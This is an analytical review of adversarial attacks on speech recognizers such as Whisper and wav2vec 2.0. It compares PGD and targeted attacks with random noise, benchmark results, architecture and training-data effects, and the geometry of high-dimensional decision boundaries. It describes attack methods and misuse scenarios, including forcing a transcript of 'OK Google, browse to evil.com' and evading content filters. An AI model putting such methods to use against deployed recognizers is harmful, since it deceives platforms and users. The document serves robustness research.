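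Differences in energy can't explain why PGD perturbations raise Whisper's error rate more than random noise does. At the same limit $\epsilon$, a perturbation that stays at the limit throughout has three times the average energy of uniform random noise, $\epsilon^2$ per sample rather than $\epsilon^2/3$. But random noise with a limit of 0.02 has at least 133 times the energy of a PGD perturbation with a limit of 0.001, and it adds less than one point to the error rate, while the perturbation adds 33.

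Wav2vec 2.0 resists the attack far better than Whisper in this experiment. The two models differ in architecture, pre-training and data, so the result doesn't show that web data made Whisper weaker. The random noise was too faint to hurt either model much, so it didn't test Whisper's advantage in heavy noise. The SpeechBrain model in Olivier and Raj's study allows a closer comparison on both points.

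### Whisper and a similar model trained on audiobooks

SpeechBrain's transformer and Whisper small have the same general design, similar sizes and almost the same error rate on clean LibriSpeech recordings. In white noise, SpeechBrain's error rate is 89.1%, compared with 46.1% for Whisper small.en and 52.0% for the multilingual Whisper small. Under PGD at 40 dB, the error rates are much closer, at 63.2%, 53.9% and 61.5% respectively. At 35 dB, SpeechBrain's is 75.9% and multilingual small's is 75.4%.

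Training on web audio thus appears to have widened the gap between the two kinds of noise, by making random noise less effective against the model while leaving optimized noise nearly as effective as before. White noise at 0 dB harms SpeechBrain 26 points more than the 40 dB perturbation does, whereas the perturbation does more harm to the two Whisper small models, by 8 and 10 points. To do as much damage as the 40 dB perturbation, random noise could be somewhat weaker than the speech for SpeechBrain, but would have to be stronger than the speech for either Whisper small model.

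Whisper small is about half as large again as SpeechBrain's model, and in both Whisper families larger models score better. To allow for this, one can estimate the scores of an imaginary Whisper with SpeechBrain's 165 million parameters by interpolating between base and small on a logarithmic scale of size:

| Model with 165M parameters | White noise, 0 dB | PGD, 40 dB |
|---|---|---|
| SpeechBrain, measured | 89.1% | 63.2% |
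| English-only Whisper, estimated | 52% | 63% |
| Multilingual Whisper, estimated | 60% | 68% |

Adjusting for model size removes the small advantage under attack but not the advantage in white noise. This estimate is crude because it relies on linear interpolation between two models, but the results for the base models alone support it. They have fewer than half as many parameters as SpeechBrain, and they do better than SpeechBrain in white noise but worse under attack.

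The same pattern appears with the other form of PGD, in which Olivier and Raj limited the change in each sample to 0.005, on a scale where the loudest possible sample is 1. The word error rate was 93.0% for SpeechBrain, 78.7% for small.en and 89.8% for multilingual small, which is 4, 33 and 38 points higher than under white noise. Olivier and Raj report an average SNR of 38 dB for these perturbations, but they are probably louder than this implies. If a perturbation stays near the 0.005 limit, an SNR of 38 dB requires speech with a typical amplitude of about 0.4, much louder than most recordings. The reported SNR may be a ratio of peaks instead of energies. The attacks that fix the SNR directly are better for comparing energy.

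Seventy-five recordings are a small sample. With 1,000 recordings, Prescott and colleagues' 95% confidence interval for Whisper base under attack, at a limit of 0.001, was 38.46% plus or minus 5.15 points. The interval narrows in proportion to the square root of the sample size, so 75 recordings with the same spread would give about plus or minus 19 points. Comparisons within Olivier and Raj's study are more precise than this suggests, because every model transcribed the same recordings. Even so, chance could easily produce Whisper small's advantage of 2 to 9 points under attack, but could hardly produce its advantage of 37 to 43 points in white noise.

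Olivier and Raj conclude that Whisper's training brought no improvement against untargeted attacks, compared with similar models trained on less data. Their evidence rules out a large improvement more convincingly than a small one. It also comes from a single comparison model, SpeechBrain, which had the advantage of being tested on the kind of speech it was trained on. On telephone calls or accented speech, SpeechBrain would make many more errors even without an attack, and Whisper might well have the lower error rate under attack for that reason alone. White noise is also only one kind of natural noise. Whisper's advantage over other models was clearer in pub noise, so a test with background talk might have shown an even wider gap between results under natural and optimized noise.

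### Making Whisper write a chosen sentence

In their targeted attack, Olivier and Raj tried to make each model transcribe 17 of the recordings as "OK Google, browse to evil.com". They adapted Carlini and Wagner's method, which lowers the loss on the target sentence $y_t$ while also keeping the perturbation small:

$$\min_{\delta}\ c \cdot L(f(x+\delta), y_t) + \|\delta\|_2^2 \quad \text{with} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty < \epsilon.$$

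The constant $c$ balances the two aims. Each time the model outputs the target, the attacker lowers $\epsilon$ by 30% and tries again with a quieter perturbation, up to eight times. For Whisper, Olivier and Raj gave the first token of the target twice the weight of the others, since every later token depends on it. The attack took 2,000 steps, or about 25 minutes per recording for Whisper medium.

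The attack succeeded on all 17 recordings against SpeechBrain, at an average SNR of 37 dB. Most Whisper models were harder to control:

| Size | English-only: success | English-only: mean SNR | Multilingual: success | Multilingual: mean SNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tiny | 94.1% | 41.3 dB | 82.3% | 36.6 dB |
| base | 100% | 38.7 dB | 76.5% | 35.1 dB |
| small | 82.4% | 40.0 dB | 52.9% | 32.0 dB |
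| medium | 76.5% | 40.5 dB | 64.7% | 29.5 dB |
| large | – | – | 82.4% | 26.6 dB |

The attack succeeded in 60 of 68 attempts on the English-only models and in 47 of 68 on the multilingual ones, across the four sizes that exist in both forms. The perturbations also had to be 4 to 11 dB louder for the multilingual models. Olivier and Raj suggest that multilingual training may help against targeted attacks. Each model's success rate comes from only 17 recordings, so a single recording changes it by 6 percentage points, but the English-only models were more vulnerable at all four sizes by both measures.

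The true difference may be larger, because the larger multilingual models may resist quiet targeted attacks better than the table suggests. The mean SNRs for multilingual medium and large, 29.5 and 26.6 dB, are below the 30 dB that Olivier and Raj required for a success. Either they didn't apply the threshold to these success rates, or the averages include failed attempts. In the first case, the 82.4% for Whisper large includes perturbations too loud to count under their own rule, and its success rate at 30 dB would be lower.

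Multilingual models have no similar advantage under untargeted attack. At 40 dB, multilingual medium and medium.en are almost the same, at 38.9% and 39.3%, and multilingual small does worse than small.en. Training that makes it harder for an attacker to force a chosen sentence may do little to prevent errors in general.

### Newer models and other attacks

*Beyond Waveform Robustness*, published in 2026, confirms that Whisper remains vulnerable. An ordinary PGD attack on Whisper small without defenses raised its word error rate on LibriSpeech from 4.75% to 61.06%. A variant of PGD that carries momentum from one step to the next raised it to 77.65%. Olivier and Raj's error rates are therefore better read as minimum estimates of the damage an attack can do.

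Nafez and colleagues attacked Whisper medium and large-v3-turbo, a newer and faster model, in three languages. They limited the perturbation to keep each sample's SNR at or above 27 dB. That allows the perturbation about 20 times as much energy as a 40 dB limit would, but still only one five-hundredth of the energy of the speech.

| Language | Whisper medium, clean | Whisper medium, attacked | large-v3-turbo, clean | large-v3-turbo, attacked |
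|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish | 15.3% | 118.1% | 13.4% | 128.0% |
| Portuguese | 22.2% | 147.9% | 16.9% | 158.6% |
| Arabic | 38.4% | 164.2% | 37.2% | 158.4% |

The newer model was slightly better on clean speech in all three languages but had a higher error rate under attack in two of them.

These experiments and Prescott and colleagues' results leave little doubt that optimized perturbations still defeat Whisper and that random noise of similar size does not. None of the three studies repeats the comparison with a similar encoder-decoder model trained only on LibriSpeech, so the narrower finding, that training on web data improved resistance to random noise but hardly improved resistance to attack, still depends mainly on Olivier and Raj's 75 recordings.

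All these attacks on Whisper are white-box attacks on digital files. Olivier and Raj acknowledge that their method can't be used on someone speaking live, because it needs the complete recording and minutes of computation. But an attacker could alter a file before uploading it, either to hide hateful speech from an automatic filter or to make an innocent recording appear hateful so that a platform removes it. An attacker could also plant false text in Whisper transcripts that developers use to train other models. The tests cover Whisper without defenses. In a brief trial by Olivier and Raj, adding random noise before recognition undid part of the damage but made Whisper somewhat less accurate on clean speech.

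Attackers can sometimes degrade a transcript without targeting its words directly, or reuse one perturbation across recordings. Olivier and Raj used a 45 dB perturbation to make Whisper medium misidentify the language, which pushed its error rate above 100% in Armenian and Lithuanian. In *Whisper Smarter, not Harder*, Wong and Shen (2025) trained short sounds that, when placed before recordings, left more than 93% of transcripts empty for two small Whisper models.

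The split between the two kinds of robustness also appears in a larger comparison of recognizers by Shah and colleagues. Whisper large-v2 had the best average score of the leading English models on unoptimized distortions such as accents, noise and echoes. Under PGD attacks tailored to each recording, with SNRs from 10 to 40 dB, its word error rate rose by an average of 53.6 points. The word error rate of wav2vec 2.0 Large, which had the worst score of that group on the unoptimized distortions, rose by an average of 31.1 points, the smallest increase of all.

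## Model size, training hours and architecture across speech recognizers

The contrast between Whisper large-v2 and wav2vec 2.0 Large comes from Speech Robust Bench (Shah et al., ICLR 2025), which compared more than 20 English recognizers on the same tests. With that many models, we can check whether each kind of robustness is related to the number of parameters, the hours of training audio or the architecture.

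### How the benchmark scores a recognizer

Speech Robust Bench has 114 test conditions. Some use real recordings, including the CHiME-6 dinner parties, the AMI meetings and 640 Common Voice clips of non-American accents. Most of the others use software to alter clean audiobooks and TED talks by adding noise, music or echo, filtering out high or low frequencies, or changing the speed, and the rest are adversarial attacks. Most of the software alterations have four levels of severity.

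For natural conditions, the score is the rise in WER divided by the difficulty of the condition, $d$:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{WER}_{\text{altered}} - \text{WER}_{\text{clean}}}{d}.$$

DNSMOS and PESQ, two programs that predict listeners' ratings, estimate how much each condition lowers speech quality, and $d$ is that estimate, rescaled. Dividing the rise in WER by $d$ makes errors under mild distortion count for more than errors under severe distortion. For example, the WER of NVIDIA's Canary model rose by 205 points on accented Spanish, and its score was about 700, so $d$ was about 0.29. The scores are therefore not percentages of wrong words, and are useful mainly for ranking models.

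For attacks, Shah and colleagues report the plain rise in WER, because the perturbations are computed from each model's own gradients, so $d$ would differ between models and make the scores hard to compare. Their main attack is untargeted PGD on each recording at SNRs of 40, 30, 20 and 10 dB. In a second, universal attack, they optimize one perturbation on separate recordings and apply it to all the test recordings.

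### How the ranking changes under attack

Lower is better in the last three columns. HuBERT, like wav2vec 2.0, is a self-supervised CTC model. Parakeet RNN-T is a transducer, which processes the audio frame by frame, as a CTC model does, but also uses the text it has already output.

| Model | Type | Parameters | Hours | Natural score | Attack on each recording | Universal attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
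| Whisper large-v2 | Encoder-decoder | 1,550M | 680,000 | 13.0 | 53.6 | 6.2 |
| Parakeet RNN-T | Transducer | 1,100M | 64,000 | 15.0 | 69.1 | 10.9 |
| Whisper medium | Encoder-decoder | 769M | 680,000 | 15.4 | 56.6 | 3.7 |
| Parakeet CTC | CTC | 1,100M | 64,000 | 15.9 | 71.2 | 8.4 |
| Canary | Encoder-decoder | 1,000M | 85,000 | 17.5 | 61.7 | 14.8 |
| wav2vec 2.0 Large, self-trained | CTC | 317M | 60,000 | 33.5 | 41.0 | 7.0 |
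| HuBERT XL | CTC | 964M | 60,000 | 33.5 | 36.8 | 13.9 |
| Whisper base | Encoder-decoder | 74M | 680,000 | 33.6 | 88.5 | 2.7 |
| wav2vec 2.0 Large | CTC | 317M | 960 | 42.4 | 31.1 | 16.6 |

The five models that perform best in natural conditions lose 54 to 71 points under attack, while the three self-supervised models lose 31 to 41. The two kinds of robustness are not simply opposed, however, since Whisper base has almost the same natural score as HuBERT XL but loses more than twice as much under attack.

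Canary led the Open ASR Leaderboard, a public ranking on which Whisper large-v2 was tenth. But Canary came fifth in the benchmark's natural conditions, because echoes, room acoustics and changes of speed or pitch harm it more than they harm Whisper.

Under the universal attack, which uses one prepared sound for all recordings, Whisper large-v2 does better than wav2vec 2.0 Large, with a rise of 6.2 points compared with 16.6.

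Even the result for attacks on each recording depends on the speech. Splitting it by dataset gives these rises in WER:

| Model | Audiobooks (LibriSpeech) | TED talks |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper base | 96.7 | 80.3 |
| Whisper medium | 51.9 | 61.3 |
| Whisper large-v2 | 43.6 | 63.6 |
| HuBERT Large | 50.0 | 13.9 |
| HuBERT XL | 54.4 | 19.1 |
| wav2vec 2.0 Large | 44.3 | 17.9 |

Whisper large-v2 and wav2vec 2.0 Large perform equally on audiobooks, so the whole gap between their averages comes from the TED talks. Canary's 61.7 covers only audiobooks, so the fair comparison is with Whisper's audiobook result of 43.6. The breakdown has no attack results for Parakeet, so Parakeet's averages may not be comparable with the others.

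Models fine-tuned on audiobooks are, oddly, much harder to attack on talks, possibly because the benchmark's attack often failed to find the worst perturbation. An earlier result supports this explanation. Olivier and Raj used Carlini and Wagner's targeted attack to make wav2vec 2.0 Large transcribe all 100 audiobook recordings they tried as a chosen sentence, at an average SNR of 32 dB. Transcribing a recording as an unrelated sentence gives a WER near 100%, so at 20 and 10 dB, where perturbations are louder, nearly every recording should have a perturbation that ruins its transcript. Those two levels alone should bring the average rise in WER over the four levels to about 48 points, even if the quieter perturbations had no effect, but the benchmark's attack reached 44.3.

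The benchmark's attack was probably also too weak to show Whisper's full vulnerability. With 200 steps of PGD, Olivier and Raj raised the original large model's WER by 44 points at 35 dB. The benchmark's average for large-v2 is no higher, although three of its four levels allow louder perturbations, the loudest with about 300 times the energy. The attack results are therefore lower bounds on the models' vulnerability, and a stronger attack could change the models' ranking.

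Subtracting the clean error rate also makes inaccurate models look more robust. In Spanish, attacks raised the WER of a small wav2vec 2.0 model by only 34 points, compared with 65 for Whisper large-v2. But the wav2vec 2.0 model already had a WER of 25.7% on clean speech, compared with Whisper's 5.8%. Under attack, their total WERs were much closer, at 60% and 71%.

### Larger models and more hours

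Shah and colleagues used outlier-resistant linear regression to relate the rise in WER to the number of parameters and, separately, to hours of training audio. Larger models lost less accuracy under both natural distortions and attacks, while more training audio made only a minor difference. Models with a lower WER on clean speech also tended to be more robust, but much less consistently under attacks than under natural distortions.

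Size also usually helps within a model family, where many other differences are removed. From Whisper base to large-v2, the number of parameters grows 21-fold and the loss under attack falls from 88.5 to 53.6 points. Whisper medium already achieves most of that improvement, and on TED talks it does slightly better than large-v2. But HuBERT XL, with three times as many parameters as HuBERT Large, loses more under attack on both datasets.

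The result for hours is harder to interpret, because the 23 English models with listed training hours fall into three clusters. Four have 960 hours, ten have between 55,000 and 85,000, and nine have more than 500,000. Those nine are all Whisper models, including several small ones that do badly under attack, so a line fitted to these points largely compares Whisper with everything else. The hours also aren't directly comparable, because Whisper's audio came with transcripts, while most of the audio used to train HuBERT and the larger wav2vec 2.0 models had none.

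A regression like this can miss a real effect. Radford and colleagues found a large benefit from more training hours when they kept Whisper's design fixed. The nearly flat line across families is therefore weak evidence that training hours don't matter under natural conditions or attacks.

### CTC models and decoders that read their own output

Shah and colleagues also grouped the models by architecture. CTC models degraded the least under adversarial attack, while transducers performed best in natural conditions. One explanation for the attack result is that a decoder takes its own earlier output as input, so its errors can compound.

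A simple calculation shows how large the effect could be. Suppose an attack gives each word a 2% chance of coming out wrong when all the earlier words are right. In a 25-word sentence, a model that predicts every word separately gets 2% of them wrong. At the other extreme is a decoder in which one wrong word ruins everything after it. The $i$-th word is then right only if the first $i$ words all are, which has probability $0.98^i$, and the expected share of wrong words is

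$$1 - \frac{1}{25}\sum_{i=1}^{25} 0.98^i \approx 22\%.$$

The errors Nafez and colleagues found in Whisper's output under attack fit this account. Most were insertions, in which Whisper either repeated itself in a loop or produced fluent text unrelated to the audio. For example, it transcribed a Portuguese sentence about a train arriving ten minutes late as a credit for volunteer subtitlers, followed by thanks for watching. CTC models mostly substituted or dropped words, and their mistakes stayed close to the disturbed sounds.

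The CTC models were still vulnerable to attack, even though they keep errors local. Nafez and colleagues ran their 27 dB attack on Whisper medium and two multilingual CTC models, wav2vec 2.0 XLSR and MMS. The table gives word error rates, then character error rates.

| Language | Whisper medium | wav2vec 2.0 XLSR | MMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish | 118% / 83% | 102% / 55% | 105% / 64% |
| Portuguese | 148% / 87% | 117% / 63% | 171% / 85% |
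| Arabic | 164% / 85% | 125% / 67% | 136% / 67% |

CTC models can exceed a 100% word error rate by breaking words into pieces. For example, the Polish word "zbiory" came out as "z biory", which counts as one substitution and one insertion. Character error rates are less sensitive to such splits, and on that measure both CTC models do better than Whisper in all three languages, though they still get more than half the characters wrong.

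Decoders don't always get stuck repeating words when attacked. In *Audio Adversarial Examples for Robust Hybrid CTC/Attention Speech Recognition*, Kürzinger et al. (2020) attacked a model that combines a decoder with CTC scores. They rarely saw repeated words or missing parts of sentences, although the WER of the normally trained model reached 92.2% in one setting. The CTC scores may have helped the decoder track its position in the audio, so a decoder without them could behave differently.

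Compounding errors also can't explain why Whisper does well in natural noise and badly under attack, because a wrong word can mislead the decoder whether noise or an attacker caused it. The difference must therefore arise before compounding begins, with Whisper making fewer initial errors in natural noise.

CTC shows no advantage in comparisons that hold more of the model fixed. The two Parakeet models have the same number of parameters and training hours, but only the transducer uses its earlier output to make each prediction. Under attack, the transducer loses 69.1 points and the CTC model loses 71.2, which is practically the same.

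Olivier and Raj compared the architectures more closely using two encoder-decoder models trained on LibriSpeech. They attacked each model, then removed its decoder and attacked the encoder alone as a CTC model. The CTC versions were easier to attack with gradients, the opposite of the benchmark's result. Under PGD, they had higher error rates. The targeted attack made both versions of the transformer model produce the chosen sentence every time, but it succeeded with a quieter perturbation on the CTC version (40 dB instead of 37). On a recurrent network, an older design, the attack succeeded for 91% of recordings at 23 dB with CTC, and for 66% at 14 dB with the decoder.

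Das and Chau (2022), in *Hear No Evil*, fine-tuned the same pre-trained encoder with a CTC output, a decoder or both. They attacked the models with targeted PGD and measured WER against the attacker's target sentence, so a higher WER means a more resistant model.

| Attack steps | Decoder only | CTC only | Trained and run with both | Trained with both, run with decoder only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
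| 500 | 93.4% | 37.5% | 61.6% | 100.0% |
| 1,000 | 72.3% | 15.2% | 37.5% | 81.3% |
| 2,000 | 49.8% | 7.1% | 20.4% | 63.3% |

The CTC output was by far the easiest to control. Even when it contributed only 30% of the final score, the combined model was less resistant than the decoder alone. Das and Chau suggest that this happens because CTC gives nearly all the probability to one symbol at a time, which lets an attacker produce very confident scores for the wrong text. Decoders might be easier to push into errors but harder to push toward a chosen transcript, which would reconcile Das and Chau's targeted results with the benchmark's untargeted ones. However, Das and Chau report the same trends when they measure errors against the correct transcript, and Olivier and Raj's untargeted PGD attacks also did more damage to CTC.

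The decoder may seem resistant partly because the attack was unfinished. In Das and Chau's experiment, its figure was still falling after 2,000 steps. Olivier and Raj suspect gradient obfuscation, in which a deep network's gradients guide the attack poorly even though harmful perturbations exist. Their transformer encoder-decoder seemed relatively robust to PGD, but Carlini and Wagner's method succeeded against it every time. Gradient obfuscation could also distort comparisons of model size, since larger Whisper models are also deeper.

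None of these comparisons isolates compounding, because switching from a decoder to CTC also changes the loss and the gradients available to the attacker. A more direct test would be to give the decoder the correct earlier words at each step on recordings whose transcripts an attack has already ruined. If it then predicted most of the next words correctly, compounding would account for most of the errors.

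### Models that differ only in training hours

Model families differ in data, loss, architecture and size all at once, and one attack recipe may suit some models better than others. A cleaner experiment would train a single design on different amounts of audio, with the same number of training steps, and attack each resulting model with its own gradients. The attack should then suit all the models about equally, so a difference in WER would suggest that training hours affect robustness. Radford and colleagues trained a suitable series of Whisper models, and Ngo and colleagues trained a suitable series on open data, but no published study appears to have attacked either.

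The nearest substitute in the benchmark is three wav2vec 2.0 Large models with 317 million parameters each. All three were fine-tuned on LibriSpeech, but two were trained on over 60 times as much audio as the third. The table gives their average losses under natural distortions and under attacks on each recording.

| Version | Hours | Natural, audiobooks | Natural, TED talks | Attack, audiobooks | Attack, TED talks |
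|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 960 | 18.9 | 20.4 | 44.3 | 17.9 |
| Self-trained | 60,000 | 12.6 | 17.0 | 58.0 | 24.0 |
| Built for robustness | 63,000 | 13.6 | 16.0 | 61.0 | 17.9 |

The two models trained on more audio did better than the third in natural conditions on both datasets, but under attack they did 14 to 17 points worse on audiobooks and no better on TED talks. This is the benchmark's closest approach to separating the effect of training hours from those of size and architecture, and it shows the same pattern as the comparison between Whisper and the SpeechBrain model. Hours weren't the only difference, however, because the self-trained version also learned from machine-made transcripts. The attack's probable weakness against wav2vec 2.0 also limits the comparison, although it affects all three models.

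Olivier and Raj fine-tuned the same pre-trained wav2vec 2.0 base model on either 100 or 960 hours of LibriSpeech, varying only the amount of transcribed speech. The extra transcribed speech cut WER on clean speech from 6.3% to 3.5%, but the targeted attack succeeded on every recording against both models, at the same average SNR of 35 dB. A genetic attack, which uses no gradients and repeatedly alters the most damaging perturbations found so far, raised WER to 13.2% for the 100-hour model and 16.6% for the 960-hour model. Each attack covered only 100 recordings, so this small difference may be chance, but there is no sign that the extra hours helped against either attack.

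In *TransferBreaker*, a 2026 paper mainly about a defence, Nafez and colleagues tested models over a much longer range of fine-tuning. They trained Whisper medium and wav2vec 2.0 XLSR for one pass over 1,000 hours of Polish parliamentary speech, saving each model after 30 hours and then at 100-hour intervals. They computed the perturbations on the public model before fine-tuning and applied them unchanged to every saved version, using 10 hours of separate recordings for the tests.

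WER on clean speech fell steadily as training hours increased, but WER on the perturbed recordings dropped by only 4 to 5 points between 30 and 1,000 hours and stayed near 82%. An attacker with only the public model can still ruin most of the output of a privately fine-tuned one.

This curve gives a lower bound on the damage a white-box attack could do. An attacker with the fine-tuned weights could reuse the public model's perturbations or search for worse ones, so the WER under the worst perturbation must be at least about 82% throughout. The attack never used the fine-tuned models' gradients, so the curve cannot show whether that worst case improved. The drop of 4 to 5 points does not necessarily mean greater resistance, because the fine-tuned model makes fewer ordinary errors and the old perturbations may fit it less well as its weights move away from the public model's.

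Olivier and Raj ran a similar test on their two wav2vec 2.0 models, with perturbations computed on the shared pre-trained model before any fine-tuning. At 30 dB, WER was 28.6% for the model fine-tuned on 100 hours and 48.8% for the one fine-tuned on 960 hours. More fine-tuning speech did little to stop perturbations from transferring in either study. But the extra hours in both came from a single kind of recording, so the amount of speech varied far more than the type.

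## Why a small optimized perturbation does what loud random noise cannot

On Whisper medium and large, Olivier and Raj found that an optimized perturbation does about as much damage as white noise roughly 40 dB louder. Much of this gap comes from the number of samples in a recording. The gap appears even in a classifier with a single flat boundary between right and wrong answers, where its size is easy to calculate.

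### One flat boundary in many dimensions

A recording of $d$ samples is a point in a space of $d$ dimensions. Consider a classifier that gives one of two answers, depending on the sign of

$$g(x) = w \cdot x + b,$$

where $w$ is a list of $d$ weights and $b$ is a constant. The points with $g(x) = 0$ form a flat boundary. Suppose the classifier is right about a recording $x$, and that the right answer stays the same when someone adds sound to it. Every point beyond the boundary is then an error. The shortest path to one runs straight along $w$ and has length

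$$D = \frac{|g(x)|}{\|w\|_2}.$$

An attacker with the weights can take this path directly, because the gradient of $g$ is $w$ at every point.

White noise $n$ changes each sample independently by a random amount with standard deviation $s$. Its total length is about $s\sqrt{d}$, because each of the $d$ squared changes averages $s^2$. But only its component along $w$, which is $w \cdot n / \|w\|_2$, moves the recording toward the boundary or away from it. This component has a standard deviation of $s$ however large $d$ is, because the contributions of the individual samples mostly cancel. The rest of the noise moves the recording parallel to the boundary, which makes no difference to the answer. The error rate in noise is therefore

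$$\mu = \Phi(-D/s),$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a normally distributed number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below $t$. Solving for the distance gives $D = -s\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$, which does not depend on $d$.

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer et al., 2019) gives an example with $s = 0.1$ and an error rate of 1%. The nearest error is then 0.23 from the original input in any number of dimensions. In three dimensions, noise typically moves the input by 0.17, less than the distance to the nearest error. In 3,072 dimensions, the size of a small color image, noise typically moves it by 5.54, so the nearest error is more than 20 times closer to the original input than the noisy input is.

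### The gap for a ten-second clip

Ten seconds of audio at Whisper's sampling rate has $d = 160{,}000$ samples, so white noise with standard deviation $s$ per sample has a length of about $400s$. If this noise causes errors 1% of the time, the nearest error is $2.33s$ away. The noise is therefore 172 times as long as the smallest harmful perturbation, a difference of about 45 dB. If the noise is as strong as the speech, that smallest perturbation has an SNR of about 45 dB and causes an error every time.

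| Error rate in noise | Distance to the nearest error | Nearest error relative to the noise |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1.28s$ | −49.9 dB |
| 1% | $2.33s$ | −44.7 dB |
| 0.1% | $3.09s$ | −42.2 dB |
| One in a million | $4.75s$ | −38.5 dB |
| One in a billion | $6.00s$ | −36.5 dB |

Cutting the error rate in noise 10,000-fold, from 1% to one in a million, forces an attacker to make the perturbation only about 6 dB louder. Narrowing the gap to 20 dB would require an error rate of about one in $10^{349}$.

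Whisper's measured gap of roughly 40 dB is of the same order. But the calculation is only an illustration, because it treats a whole transcript as one yes-or-no outcome. Whisper medium and large also got 33% to 40% of the words wrong in the loud noise, so the 1% row doesn't describe them. Still, the number of samples can produce a gap of this size without any unusual weakness in Whisper.

### Between random noise and a full attack

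Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved a more general result, which also covers attackers with limited freedom. They choose $m$ directions at random and let the attacker combine these in any proportions, but use no others. Let $r^*$ be the smallest harmful perturbation of any kind, and $r^*_m$ the smallest one that the restricted attacker can make. For a linear classifier, with high probability,

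$$\|r^*_m\|_2 \approx \sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}\; \|r^*\|_2.$$

When $m = 1$, the attacker has one random noise pattern and can only change its volume or flip its sign. When $m = d$, the attacker can use every direction, as in an ordinary white-box attack. The approximation is close when $m$ is at least a few hundred. At $m = 1$ it gives only the order of magnitude, because a single random direction may be almost parallel to the boundary.

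For the ten-second clip, a single random pattern must be about 400 times as large as the best perturbation, or 52 dB louder. An attacker limited to 1,600 random directions, 1% of the total, needs a perturbation only 10 times as large as the best one, so even a little control over direction provides most of the advantage of a full attack.

Fawzi and colleagues extended the result to boundaries that curve only slightly and tested it on four image classifiers with 1,000 images each. For $m$ between $d/100$ and $d/4$, the restricted perturbations averaged 1.00 to 1.10 times the predicted size.

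The same geometry makes random noise a poor test for vulnerability to attack. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, considered random perturbations drawn evenly from a ball of radius $R$ around an input. If a flat boundary lies at distance $D$, the chance that one of them crosses it is at most

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{D^2}{R^2}\right)^{d/2}.$$

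For the ten-second clip, random noise drawn from a ball with a radius 100 times the distance to the boundary has a chance below 2 in 10,000 of crossing the boundary. If the radius is 10 times the distance, the chance is below one in $10^{349}$.

Sutton and colleagues also tested ResNet50, an image classifier whose inputs contain 150,528 numbers, nearly as many as the clip. Their attack changed its answer on 94.2% of the images. For each of these vulnerable images, they then tried 2,000 random perturbations, up to 10 times as large as the smallest harmful one they had found. The random perturbations caused errors on only 2.5% of those images. If the boundary were flat, the figure should have been practically zero, so for these few images either the attack missed a smaller harmful perturbation or the boundary was far from flat.

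Direction matters for speech recognizers too. If the boundary were flat and the same for all inputs, a perturbation along $w$ would push many recordings toward it. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems* (2019) describes a single perturbation that fooled a recognizer on 65% of recordings while changing no audio sample by more than 100 units. Random noise with the same limit fooled it far less often.

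### From errors in noise to errors nearby

Ford and colleagues tested whether adversarial examples are closer than a network's errors in noise would predict. They studied classifiers for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and ImageNet, a larger set with 1,000 classes. For each test image, they found the noise level $s$ at which the network misclassified a fraction $\mu$ = 1% of noisy copies, then used PGD to search for the nearest error, at distance $D$. Most images lay close to the line $D = -s\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$, which is what a flat decision boundary would give.

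The line is a rough guide for any one image. Ford and colleagues added noise to a photograph of a panda, and an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies as a miniature poodle. If the boundary were flat, that rate would put the nearest poodle error at a distance of 0.246, and PGD found one at 0.189. An attack that accepted any wrong label found an error at 0.024, about a tenth of the distance predicted for the poodle error.

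They also applied a theorem that requires no flat boundary, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. Suppose that Gaussian white noise with standard deviation $s$, added to an input, causes errors at a rate $\mu$ below one half. Then at least half of the noisy copies lie within a distance of

$$-s\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

of an error. This holds for any classifier whatever. A flat boundary is the best case, since it keeps noisy copies as far from errors as the error rate allows. Ford and colleagues estimated these distances for five networks, and all five were already close to the limit. A network near the limit can gain more distance only by making fewer errors in noise.

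The theorem, however, covers only the noisy copies, not the clean input at their center. A classifier could be right everywhere inside a sphere around a clean ten-second clip and wrong everywhere outside it. If 1% of noisy copies fall outside, the sphere's radius is about $401.6s$. A typical noisy copy is then $1.6s$ from an error, but the clean clip is $401.6s$ from one, so the 45 dB gap does not exist for the clean clip. The evidence that clean inputs are close to errors comes from the PGD measurements on image networks and, for Whisper, from the attacks themselves.

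The theorem also applies to speech if any transcript with a wrong word counts as an error. If white noise causes errors in 1% of the noisy versions of a ten-second clip, then for at least half of those versions, some added perturbation about 45 dB below the noise must be enough to produce an error. At an SNR of 0 dB the theorem adds little, because most transcripts probably contain a wrong word already.

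### The dispute over independence

Ford and colleagues concluded that errors in noise and adversarial examples are two forms of the same phenomenon, so improving one kind of robustness should improve the other. In the same year, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019) concluded in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* that the two kinds of robustness are independent.

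Laugros and colleagues trained versions of ResNet-18, a small image network, on five broad classes of animals from ImageNet. They trained one version only on ordinary images, another also on images with ten common perturbations, and a third also on PGD attacks. They scored each version by dividing its accuracy on altered images by its accuracy on clean ones, so 1 means no loss.

| Test | Ordinary training | Trained on common perturbations | Trained on PGD attacks |
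|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Blur | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Contrast | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| Brightness | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| Translation | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| Mean of all ten | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| White-box PGD | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.42 |

The claim of independence rests partly on the mean of 0.85, which training on attacks left unchanged. The mean stayed the same because losses on contrast, brightness and translation canceled out large gains on noise and blur. Ford and colleagues reported the same pattern. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network did better than the ordinary one in noise but worse under the most severe contrast change, where its accuracy was 55% and the ordinary network's was 86%. The two groups' measurements therefore agree on Gaussian noise, the only natural condition that the flat-boundary formula describes.

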